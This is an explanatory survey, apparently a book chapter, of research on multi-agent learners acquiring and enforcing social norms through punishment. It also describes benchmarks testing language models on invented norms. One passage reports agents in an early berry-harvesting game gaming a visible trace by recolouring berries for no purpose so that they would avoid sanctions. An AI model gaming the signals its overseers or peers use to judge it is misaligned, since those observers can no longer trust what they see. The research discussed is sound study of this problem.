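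A reinforcement learner cannot respond to an announced threat, because it learns only from rewards it has received. To train such a learner, Brafman and Tennenholtz used an embedded teacher, an agent controlled by the designer that plays a game with the learner and influences it only through its moves. The learner received 10 when both cooperated, 13 for defecting against a cooperator, −13 for cooperating against a defector, and −6 when both defected. The teacher played tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, so it punished each defection one round later.

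Tit-for-tat gave disappointing results with a student that kept one estimate per action and counted only the immediate reward. Such a student attributes the teacher's retaliation to whatever it is doing when the retaliation comes. If it has just gone back to cooperating, it receives a reward of −13 and learns that cooperation is bad. A milder teacher, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, did better. The same teaching worked far better on a Q-learner that could see the previous round's moves and had a discount factor of 0.9. If it explored enough, it cooperated almost 100% of the time.

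Brafman and Tennenholtz explain the difference with a rough test. Let a be the student's payoff when both cooperate, b when only the student cooperates, c when only the student defects, and d when both defect. A student that initially cooperates half the time, and looks one round ahead, should learn to cooperate if

a + b + γ(a + c) > c + d + γ(b + d)

The terms without γ come from the current round, when the teacher is equally likely to make either move, and the terms with γ come from the next round, when the teacher copies the student's previous move. With the payoffs above, the test reduces to −3 + 23γ > 7 − 19γ, which holds when γ is above about 0.24. In simulations with other payoffs and discount factors, cooperation was almost always below 20% when the left side was smaller and usually above 65% when the left side was larger by more than 8, but the test was a poor predictor of cooperation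 between those points.

### What learning adds to the condition

A delayed fine counts for less. If it arrives n rounds after the act, the condition becomes qγⁿF > g. With 40% detection, a fine of 10, a gain of 3 and γ = 0.9, the expected fine still exceeds the gain after a delay of two rounds (3.24) but falls below it after three (2.92). This condition also assumes that the learner's observations let it connect the fine to the act. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests a look-back window, which also lowers the rewards of the recent steps that contributed to the offence.

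The learner also has to experience the penalty. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, an agent that currently prefers to comply tries a violation about once in 20 rounds. At 40% detection it is fined about once in 50 rounds, so it estimates the value of violating from very few cases, and luck matters a good deal. At 20% detection, a violation is worth 1 on average and compliance 0. But if α = 0.1 and the estimate for violating stands at 1, two fines in a row lower it to −0.52. The learner then complies until two exploratory violations have gone unpunished, which takes at least 40 rounds or so. A fine too small to deter an agent that knew the odds can therefore restrain a learner for a while. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's simulations, students that explored very little learned less from tit-for-tat than from being paired with another Q-learner.

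The detection rate q may also change. If the punishers are learners too, and punishing lowers their own reward, q depends on what they learn.

### Who pays for punishment?

*Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) uses a standard model of costly punishment. A punisher contributes to the common pot like any cooperator and also pays a cost for each defector it fines. The fine is larger than the punisher's cost.

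In the four-player public goods game described earlier, suppose that one player holds back and that two of the three contributors punish, each paying 0.3 to fine the defector 0.6:

| Player | Before fines | After fines |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Each of two punishers | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contributor that does not punish | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The defector would have earned 1 by contributing, so it has a reason to change its behavior. If it does, all four players benefit equally, though only two of them gave up payoff to punish it. This is second-order free-riding, and it tempts the punishers too. One punisher is enough to make holding back unprofitable, so each would rather let the other punish. If neither does, the defector earns 1.5 again. Learning strengthens the temptation, because a punisher loses 0.3 at once, while the benefit comes later and would have come anyway if someone else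 had punished.

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) describe and rerun his simulation in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*. It has 20 agents, each with four chances to defect per generation. Defecting raises an agent's score by 3 and lowers every other agent's by 1. An agent that sees a defection can punish it, which lowers its own score by 2 and the defector's by 9. Each agent has a boldness, the highest risk of detection at which it will still defect, and a vengefulness, the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. Agents with high scores leave more copies in the next generation.

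With ordinary punishment alone, the norm usually collapses. Under the metanorm, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it can itself lose 9 to each agent that notices, so the deterrence condition now applies to the bystander. Suppose each of the 18 other agents notices this leniency with probability S and always punishes it. The bystander loses 2 by punishing the defection and an average of 18 × 9 × S by letting it pass, so it is better off punishing whenever S is above about 1.2%. With the metanorm, the norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's runs, each of which lasted 100 generations.

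Galan and Izquierdo ran the simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run. The collapse happens because very timid agents defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see, and an agent that fails to punish such a defection is just as likely to go unnoticed. Lenient agents multiply because they avoid the payoff loss from punishing, and bold agents then multiply too. Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 preserved the norm in almost all runs, because more frequent defections gave enforcers more chances to catch lenient agents.

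The result also depends on extreme penalties. In one round, an agent can gain at most 3 by defecting, but can lose up to 171 as punishment for defecting and up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the penalty for leniency and the punisher's loss from imposing it to a tenth, the norm quickly collapsed. The model also gives each agent the same vengefulness toward defectors and lenient bystanders. If the two could vary separately, the free-riding problem would return, because agents could punish defectors but leave others to punish the bystanders.

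*Overcoming Omniscience in Axelrod's Model* (Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues, 2011) replaces the evolution in Axelrod's model with learning. After each round, an agent with a below-average score raises or lowers its boldness and vengefulness by one-seventh, depending on how defecting and punishing have affected its score. An agent can punish a bystander for letting a defection go unpunished only if it saw the defection itself. The norm against defecting held in all 1,000 runs of a million steps each.

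This record is much better than that of the evolving agents, but the update rule contributes to it. A below-average agent that has lost no reward through either punishing or being lenient becomes more vengeful by default. This default counteracts the drift that destroyed Axelrod's norm, and a learner guided only by its own reward would not have it. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) applies the metanorm idea to language-model agents.

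### Paying agents to punish

A designer can also reward punishment directly. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested this in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), using groups of five agents that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which poses the same conflict as the donation game. The agents were Q-learners that used neural networks in place of tables. Each had one network for playing, another for punishing, and a third for choosing a partner if the experiment allowed it. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each experiment 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds per run.

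After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in another game (third-party punishment), or both, depending on the experiment. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and its target's by 3. Every agent also had a public reputation score. Cooperating raised it by 1 and punishing a defector raised it by 2, while defecting lowered it by 1 and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In half the experiments, agents saw these scores and chose their partners, and the chosen agent could not refuse.

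The deciding factor was the reward for punishing a defector. When it was 7, punishers made a net loss of 3. None of the groups learned to punish, and all ended in defection. A better reputation, and the partners it might attract, did not make up for the loss. When the reward was 12, punishers made a net profit of 2, and every group learned to cooperate. The groups still differed in how they got there and what it cost them:

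| Who could punish | Final cooperation | Final total reward | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners only | Lowest | Highest | Dies out |
| Third parties only | Higher | In between | Continues |
| Both | Highest | Lowest | Continues |

Under direct punishment, the agents at first punished cooperators and defectors alike, and defection stayed high until about episode 350. The many defectors gave the agents plenty of practice at distinguishing profitable from unprofitable punishment. After about episode 140 they increasingly punished only defectors, and cooperation eventually rose. Opportunities for profitable punishment then became scarce, the remaining defectors faced less pressure, and cooperation settled somewhat below its peak.

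Agents directed third-party punishment mostly at defectors from early on, and cooperation rose quickly. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the agents then met too few defectors to finish learning whom not to punish. Punishing a defector lowers the group's total reward by 1 (the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3), but punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. Groups that allowed both kinds of punishment had twice as many opportunities to punish cooperators by mistake, which is why they earned the least reward despite cooperating the most. The ranking by reward therefore depends heavily on the gains and losses the experimenters assigned to punishment.

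Partner choice had a smaller effect. It raised cooperation under direct punishment and smoothed out small cycles in which defection and punishment rose and fell, but it slightly slowed learning under third-party punishment. When agents could see reputations while deciding whom to punish, defection took over. Without punishment or partner choice, agents that could see reputations and past moves all ended up defecting. Groups of up to 30 agents behaved much like groups of five.

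These experiments show that learners will punish if they are rewarded for it, but not who would provide the reward. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the reward to letting enforcers take an offender's property. But the offender loses only 3 and the reward is 12, so the rest must come from outside. The environment also determines which punishments count as just. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) criticises methods that rely on reputation systems or assume that punishing benefits the punisher, and instead tries to guide agents towards learning an effective punishment policy.

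### Sharing the cost of enforcement

Group members can also pay for enforcement together. In one scheme that Dasgupta and Musolesi describe, everybody contributes to a fund for fines before the game starts. Even when nobody defects, this reveals who won't contribute, so the scheme avoids the weakness that made Axelrod's metanorm fail. It also moves the group towards a central authority, which may be hard to set up among agents with different owners.

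Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, leave enforcement to individual agents but make it compulsory. They ask how a group can fill jobs that are necessary but unrewarded. In one of their two games, agents on a grid interact with their eight neighbours and choose to be hunters, foragers, cleaners or soldiers. Hunting earns more than foraging but needs several hunters close together. Cleaners stop waste from building up around them, and soldiers protect their neighbours from attacks that reduce a payoff to zero, but neither job earns anything. Selfish learners all became foragers.

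A norm in this model is a table that sets, for each pair of roles, how much an agent in one role gives to or takes from a neighbour in the other. A search program changed the table at random and kept changes that raised the group's average payoff minus a small deduction for each extra rule. In a setting with heavy waste and no attacks, one search arrived at two rules: hunters take 1.45 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.60 to each neighbouring cleaner.

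A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters then earns 4.8. A hunter makes 6 and keeps 5.4 after paying one cleaner. If the cleaner started hunting, waste would eventually reduce its payoff to zero. If a hunter became a second cleaner, only seven hunters would be left to pay it, and it would earn 4.2. Neither gains by switching, so selfish learners can settle into this arrangement. The sanction works here mainly as a wage, and it transfers reward between agents without destroying any.

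Groups with sanctions came closest to the payoffs that a central program reached by assigning every role itself. They did better than groups of altruists, which learned from their neighbours' average payoff rather than their own. The search for a norm was less reliable in the second game, in which herders share a pasture. When the search penalised extra rules, only 4 of 30 searches in one of the game's five settings, and 7 of 30 in another, found rules that kept the pasture alive.

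Yaman and colleagues assume away second-order free-riding by having every agent apply the table whether or not it gains by doing so. They justify this by supposing that a metanorm exists. They also point out that compulsory sanctions can teach a group any behaviour, useful or not. Their norms were useful because the search program selected them for the group's payoff, which no agent in the game was trying to raise.

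### How punishment misfires

Even well-aimed punishment reduces the group's total reward unless it transfers the lost reward to another agent. In the four-player example, the fines and the reward spent imposing them reduce the group's total from 3 to 1.2 in that round. If the defector reforms, the total rises to 4 per round, so two rounds of cooperation make up for the loss. If it doesn't reform, or if each agent keeps trying defection as part of its exploration, the group keeps losing reward. The groups with both kinds of punishment show that a designer who tracks only the cooperation rate will miss this loss.

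Punishment can also teach a learner to do nothing. Suppose an agent can help others for a reward of 2, exploit them for 3, or wait for 0. Punishers fine 40% of exploitation, but they mistake 25% of helpful acts for exploitation and fine those too. The agent's average rewards depend on the size of the fine:

| Fine | Help | Exploit | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
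| 10 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Only fines between about 6.7 and 8 make helping the best choice. With a smaller fine, exploitation is still more profitable, and with a larger one, the agent stops acting. Raising the fine, the usual advice when detection rates are low, fails here because it makes errors more harmful as well as strengthening the deterrent.

Idowu and colleagues raise this problem for pricing programs. They describe experiments by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers learned to collude to keep prices high. A penalty for pricing above the market average reduced the collusion, and large penalties nearly eliminated it. But a sanction against all coordination could also stop agents from cooperating in legitimate and efficient ways, and current detection methods struggle to distinguish such cooperation from collusion.

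A learner that has stopped acting is also slow to discover that it has become too cautious. If the punishers become more accurate, it can learn this from its own experience only by occasionally acting, and each time it risks another fine. It could learn faster, and without that risk, by watching which acts other agents are fined for.

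## Learning a group's rules from the sanctions it gives

Suppose a newcomer to a café knows that the regulars forbid leaving by one of its three doors, but doesn't know which one. The newcomer could pick a door and risk a fine, or watch other customers leave. If the regulars fine every violation and nothing else, one fine at the left door is enough to show that it is forbidden, no matter who is fined. If someone leaves by the left door without being fined, the forbidden door must be one of the other two.

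When enforcement is patchy, an unpunished exit is weaker evidence. The newcomer starts with a probability of 1/3 that the left door is the forbidden one. If the regulars fine only 40% of violations, one unpunished exit on the left lowers that probability to

(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 1) ≈ 0.23

and five of them lower it to about 0.04. The newcomer pays no fines to learn this.

An ordinary Q-learner cannot learn from seeing another agent fined, because that fine does not change the learner's Q-table. It would need another component that uses the sanctions it sees to predict whether its own actions would be sanctioned.

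### A classifier trained on a public record

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent built for video games in which players can zap one another with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. All the agents share a record of who zapped whom, but none can see another's rewards or policy. Road traffic is similar. Competing car makers may refuse to publish their cars' reward functions, but other drivers can still honk at a car that drives badly.

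Whenever agent i has agent j within range, the record gains an entry containing what i saw (c) and whether it zapped (z = 1) or held fire (z = 0). Holding fire counts as approval. Each agent uses these entries to train its own classifier Ψ, a neural network that estimates the probability that the group would disapprove in a given situation. The classifier's error on one entry is

−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))

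If agent i zapped, the error is 1.61 when the classifier's estimate was 0.2 and 0.22 when it was 0.8. Training reduces these errors, which raises the estimate in situations where agents tend to zap and lowers it where they tend not to.

Zaps are rare, so Vinitsky and colleagues average the classifier's errors separately for opportunities where agents zapped and those where they didn't, then give both averages equal weight. A well-trained classifier's estimate therefore exceeds 0.5 wherever agents zap more often than their overall rate. If they zap at 2% of all opportunities but at 5% when the target is grey, the estimate for grey targets is about 0.72. The classifier then treats being grey as disapproved, even though agents don't zap grey targets 95% of the time.

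The agent's internal reward depends on this estimate:

- +α if it zaps when Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps when Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not zap

In one game α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, and in the other they were 1 and 2. This reward has no term for following the norm itself. The agent learns to comply because the other agents, which are all learning to punish what the group punishes, zap it when it breaks the norm.

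The internal reward also replaces the external reward that Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishers needed. But it works only if designers build it into their agents, and an agent whose owner left it out would be a second-order free-rider.

### What the groups settled on

Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which agents must both agree on what to do and share the work. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat and replant red, green and blue berries. Berries of each colour grow faster as that colour fills more of the field, so a field of one colour produces berries about three times as fast as an even mixture of all three. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. In a version of Clean Up, two kinds of pollution hold back the apples that agents eat, and cleaning helps only if agents mostly clean the same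 kind. In both games an agent takes on the colour of its latest work and can turn grey when it eats without working, so free-riders are easy to spot.

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared their agents with ordinary learners that used the same learning algorithm. Groups with classifiers concentrated better on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and higher in the cleaning game, but the agents directed more of their zaps at those not working towards the group's dominant colour.

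The dominant colour depends on chance. The classifiers pick up whatever weak pattern of zapping appears in early, nearly random play, and the internal reward then strengthens it. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents eat berries as they come, a blue field yields an average of 1 point per berry, a third less than the 1.5 from a red or green field. The blue norm is still better for the group than no norm, because an even mixture yields about 1.33 points per berry but grows only a third as many berries. The group would score higher with a red norm, but an agent that starts replanting in red risks a zap.

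In further runs of the cleaning game, agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record, which contains many more examples. The classifier normally stopped learning after 50 million steps in this game. When it kept learning, the group's return rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Once agents have given up a bad behaviour, the record contains no new examples of anyone punishing it, and the classifier may stop classifying it as wrong. Or stray zaps at cooperators may train the classifier to classify cooperating as wrong. Freezing the classifier prevents both problems, but a frozen classifier can't adapt if the norm later changes.

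The classifier judges from a single image, so it can learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible trace. In an early version of the berry game, agents learned to control this trace by repeatedly recolouring berries for no productive reason, so that others would not mistake them for free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped this by changing how agents turn grey. The method also needs an accurate record, since a classifier trained on false reports would learn a false norm.

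### Why a pointless rule can help a group

A norm of planting blue does harm compared with the alternatives, but other arbitrary rules have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Two lines of work suggest that groups can benefit from having some rules of this kind. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if nobody else gains materially when an agent follows it. Their example comes from ethnographers who lived among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers on their arrows, keep the arrows warm in smoke, and carry far more than they need. On nine hunting trips they took 402 arrows and used 9. One man who makes long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialise with the village. A machine that learned arrow-making by copying only the useful steps would break the same rules.

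Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that members can learn from silly rules whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, each interaction involves a possible victim, a bystander and an outsider who breaks the rule unless the bystander is willing to punish. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members do not know how many others are punishers, and they may leave the group at any time for a payoff of 0.

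A member learns something about how many punishers there are from every interaction, including those over silly rules, where a bystander who doesn't punish does no damage. In the model, silly interactions are in addition to the important ones, so if 95% of all interactions concern silly rules, a member gets 19 extra observations for each important interaction. When punishers lose nothing by signaling their willingness to punish, this extra information only helps.

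Members lose something each time they signal, which limits the benefit. Suppose 80% of members are punishers and a member is the victim in half its interactions, so it gains 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3 on average from each important interaction. If it loses 0.02 each time it signals and there are 20 interactions for every important one, a punisher loses 0.4 to gain 0.3 and should leave. In simulations with that loss per signal, groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. When the loss was small enough, groups with many silly rules were better at surviving a false alarm about how many members punish. They also broke up sooner when there really were too few punishers, which spared their members further losses.

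Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, found a different benefit, practice. Their agents have to learn from raw images how to move, gather berries and aim a punishing beam. There are 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, the poison cuts the value of each later berry to 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it has trouble learning which one was poisonous.

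A taboo can solve this credit-assignment problem. Eating a taboo berry marks an agent with a colour change that other agents can see but it cannot. Punishing a marked agent takes 35 points from it and gives the punisher a net gain of 15. If the target is unmarked, it still loses 35, but the punisher loses 20. The penalty comes much sooner than the poison's effects, and because a berry is worth only 4 points, it is enough to deter violations if others punish more than about 11% of them.

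Köster and colleagues trained separate populations of 12 agents, eight of which played at a time, under three sets of rules. Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. When the berry was taboo, they learned in a fixed order, first to stop punishing unmarked agents, then to punish marked ones well, and finally to avoid the berry. Avoidance came last because eating the berry carried little risk of punishment until agents punished reliably.

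In the third set of rules, a harmless berry was taboo as well. Agents that eat at random break a taboo with 1 berry in 24 when there is one taboo and 1 in 12 when there are two, so the second taboo gives them twice as many early chances to practise punishing. The mark looks the same for both taboos, so learning to enforce the silly rule also helps them enforce the important one. These populations ate more taboo berries at first but fewer later on, although there were twice as many to avoid, and they spent less time poisoned throughout. Some populations with only the important rule went back to punishing agents indiscriminately after they had learned to punish the right ones, but none with the additional silly rule did.

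The silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, most clearly in the third and fourth tenths. Each correct punishment still reduced the group's total reward by 20 points, and enforcing a taboo on a harmless berry was always wasteful in itself. The rule's advantage tended to be larger when more types of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify, though the trend was uneven.

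Enforcement was easier than usual in this experiment because punishers earned a net reward, which removed second-order free-riding, and because the game itself marked each violation. Vinitsky and colleagues note that a 2022 follow-up by Köster's group also relied on a hand-written classification of right and wrong. Their own agents have to learn that classification, so they can settle on blue berries.

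### Messages and hints

A person who is fined learns that they did something wrong, but not what it was. *Punish and Voice* (2013) describes a public goods game in which people could punish one another, send messages about the norm, or do both, and reports that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with such a message. The researchers also simulated agents whose probability of contributing depended partly on self-interest and partly on how prominent the norm had become. They built the simulation to check whether these two influences could explain what people did, so they assumed that messages matter and did not test whether an agent would learn to respond to them.

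Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, made a similar comparison with reinforcement learners. They simulated 100 agents in a pandemic, 30 of them infected at the start. Agents move between home, a park, a café and a clinic, and the norm forbids visibly ill agents to enter public places. Healthy agents can respond to a violation in three ways:

- A sanction forces the offender into quarantine, which has a reward of −1.
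- A "tell" is an explicit message that names the violation and the punishment it may bring.
- A hint, such as a cold manner, leaves the offender to infer what it did wrong.

Bystanders in the same place can also see these responses and learn from them. The agent treats a tell or a hint as a forecast of a penalty, not a penalty in itself, and adds it to its ordinary reward as a shaping reward, an extra term that steers learning towards or away from certain actions. Tzeng and colleagues give a tell 50% of the weight of an actual sanction and a hint 30%, so a warning about quarantine counts as −0.5 if it is a tell and −0.3 if it is a hint.

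The study compared five societies: one with no social responses, one with sanctions only, and three that combined sanctions with expressed emotions, with tells, or with hints. It adjusted how often agents communicated so that each society received a similar amount of information. A norm counted as established when more than 90% of agents behaved in the same way. Over 20 runs, the society with hints established the norm faster than the others. Its agents also incurred fewer sanctions and were more satisfied overall.

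The comparison with bare sanctions does not isolate the effect of hints, because agents in the hint society also had internal rewards for guilt and pleasure. The society with expressed emotions is a better comparison because it had those rewards but no shaping. The designers fixed the meaning and weight of a hint, so the agents didn't have to work out what it meant. Every message was also honest, and the norm was in place from the start. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a warning before the penalty speeds up learning when the receiver understands and believes it.

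### Testing language models on norms they cannot know

A language-model agent can write down a guess about the norm and revise it as it watches, so it does not need a purpose-built classifier. Testing this ability is difficult because models already know many human norms from their training data. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on 50 invented, arbitrary norms. Some control access, such as a ban on leaving by the bottom door. Some set a procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Others prescribe the shape of a queue, or allocate seats and doors by shirt colour.

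The model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a place such as a café or a bank, along with five to nine other agents that follow simple programs. Its task is to reach a target and then leave. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X for one step, which everyone can see. The newcomer's reward at each step is

task reward − λ × (1 if it was sanctioned, otherwise 0)

with λ = 20. Each of the two goals is worth 10, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

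The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to see. At every step the model chooses a move and updates its written belief about the norm. The experimenters then fix that belief and test the model in new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without a violation. These are the percentages for new episodes in the café:

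| | Access | Procedure | Queueing | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Best reinforcement learner | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

Four smaller open models did far worse. Ministral-3-8B reached 3.3%, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 1.3%, and GLM-4.6V-Flash and Llama-3.2-11B never succeeded. In unfamiliar places, Claude Opus 5 dropped slightly, to 51.3%, so most of what it had learned did not depend on the café's layout.

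The models' main difficulty was working out the norm. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, and GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its joint success when the experimenters told it the rule. The best human performance on each of 25 norms averaged 88%, so the norms are learnable, but this average doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

Penalties led the reinforcement learners to wait instead of pursuing their goals, a failure familiar from ordinary punishment. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each norm for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the two versions they tried completed 98% to 100% of their goals in the café but seldom kept the norm. With both penalties, goal completion fell to 10.7% and 16.0%, and joint success rose by only 1.3 and 4 points. The penalised learners waited on about 55% of their steps, and in about a fifth of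 test episodes they waited the whole time.

### Learning from other agents' sanctions

Li and colleagues also tracked how accurate the language models' beliefs were during the 200 steps. Accuracy rose over roughly the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone from another group. It then saw others make 173 such moves without a sanction, but gave up the belief only when it received a sanction itself.

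NormGym sanctions every violation immediately, so by the reasoning in the three-doors example, those 173 moves should have ruled out the belief much earlier. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on others' experience and their own.

The design of the test may explain part of the gap. According to the paper's appendix, the text prompt mentioned the newcomer's own sanctions, while the marks on other agents appeared in the image. The memory of recent steps also recorded whether the newcomer had received a sanction, and the appendix mentions no such record for others. A model that reads text more reliably than small marks in a picture would learn more from its own sanctions than from other agents', even if it reasoned equally well about both. A test that presented every agent's sanctions in the same format would help separate this effect from a difference in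 reasoning.

The models' final beliefs also included much that was not part of the norm. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 wrote down, 43% were spurious, meaning the norm neither stated nor implied them, and another 29% only restated the task. In one run, it correctly described a queue that bends left but also invented an exit route and several no-go areas. Such extra rules do not necessarily cause violations, but they can make an agent avoid things the group allows.

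### Training the skill directly

Li and colleagues then tried to teach norm learning to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They divided the norms into 33 for training and 17 for testing, and trained a separate copy of the model on each of the four families of norms. There were four training tasks:

- Norm selection: read a history of the interaction and pick the true norm from a list.
- Compliant action: choose an efficient next move that keeps the norm.
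- Norm judgment: decide whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm.
- Action and judgment: a half-and-half mixture of the last two.

In each case the model wrote four answers to the same prompt, and a program scored them. Each answer's training signal was its score minus the average score of the other three. If only one answer was right, that answer received +1 and each wrong answer received −1/3, apart from small adjustments for formatting. The first two columns below give accuracy on the training task itself, using norms the model had not trained on. The last two give results on the full NormGym test with the same norms, where the untrained model had a joint success of 0% and completed 23.5% of its goals.

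| Training task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Joint success | Goals completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm selection | 16.6 | 47.0 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Compliant action | 26.0 | 55.7 | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Norm judgment | 53.4 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Action and judgment | 39.7 | 70.2 | 13.7 | 44.1 |

The model clearly learned the exercises, but this helped it little when it had to learn a norm from scratch. The best result, 13.7%, is 7 successes in 51 episodes from a single training run, so the ranking of the four tasks is uncertain. After training, the model's beliefs still barely changed when it saw other agents' sanctions.

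One reason may be that each exercise gives the model a ready-made history and asks for a single answer, while the full test requires it to form a guess, notice evidence against it and remember the result over 200 steps. Only the answer counts towards the exercise score, so a model can improve without getting better at revising its beliefs. The experiment also used a much smaller model than the ones that did well on NormGym, and larger models might gain more.

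### Copying habits along with the norm

Learning norms by watching others is also hard because people in a group share habits that nobody enforces. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can tell such habits from norms. A newcomer joins two other agents in discussing difficult multiple-choice questions. The two follow a hidden norm about how to write, such as including a smiley or using the invented word "plok" for "therefore". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, they share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. If the message breaks the norm, they exclude the newcomer by replying only "No response", a sanction that doesn't indicate what it did wrong.

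The newcomer was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and the other two agents ran on GPT-5 Nano. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more and more often. A record of past discussions was not enough for it to learn the norm, and using a version of Claude Sonnet in this role barely helped. Wynn and colleagues therefore added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the norm before sending it. They tried four designs:

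- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble messages from past discussions.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in words and then applies the description.
- Contrastive compares the group's messages with newcomer messages that met with refusal.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.

Across 48 norms, modules that ran on Gemma 4 31B followed the norm an average of 68.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B and 34.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The best design was Direct Edit, which never states a rule, at 61.4%. Norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase were the easiest, and those that required an exact count were the hardest, at 17.2%. Some failures therefore come from difficulty carrying out a rule rather than discovering it.

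Wynn and colleagues then gave the other agents habits that had no bearing on whether they would reply. One agent might write everything in lower case, for example, while the other used many exclamation marks. The newcomer could in principle identify the norm as what both agents had in common. But modules that followed the norm better also copied more of the irrelevant habits. In one case the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but the module's description of the norm also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Modules that paid attention to refusals still copied irrelevant habits, though somewhat less.

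Copying everything can be a sensible strategy when it has no drawback, since an unnecessary star does no harm and a missing symbol means exclusion. Young children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied fewer of them when copying had a drawback. To test whether models do the same, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words, told both it and its module about the limit, and gave the other agents lengthy habits, such as opening each message with a Shakespearean sonnet. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the symbol. But accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply with nearly all combinations of module and model, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B.

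An agent could settle the question by leaving out one habit, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the others still reply. Leave-one-out blame uses the same comparison, but it leaves out members of a team instead of features of a message. The modules in the study could not plan such tests because a fixed schedule decided when the newcomer watched and when it took part. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should check whether a message would have been refused without a given feature.

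Stronger models may already copy other agents less. In NormGym, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms and never mistook the habit for the norm, though in one case it interpreted the pauses as a sign of queueing rules and missed the forbidden door. This was an easier test because the model had already learned these norms successfully, but the model was also much more capable than any module in *Reading the Room*.

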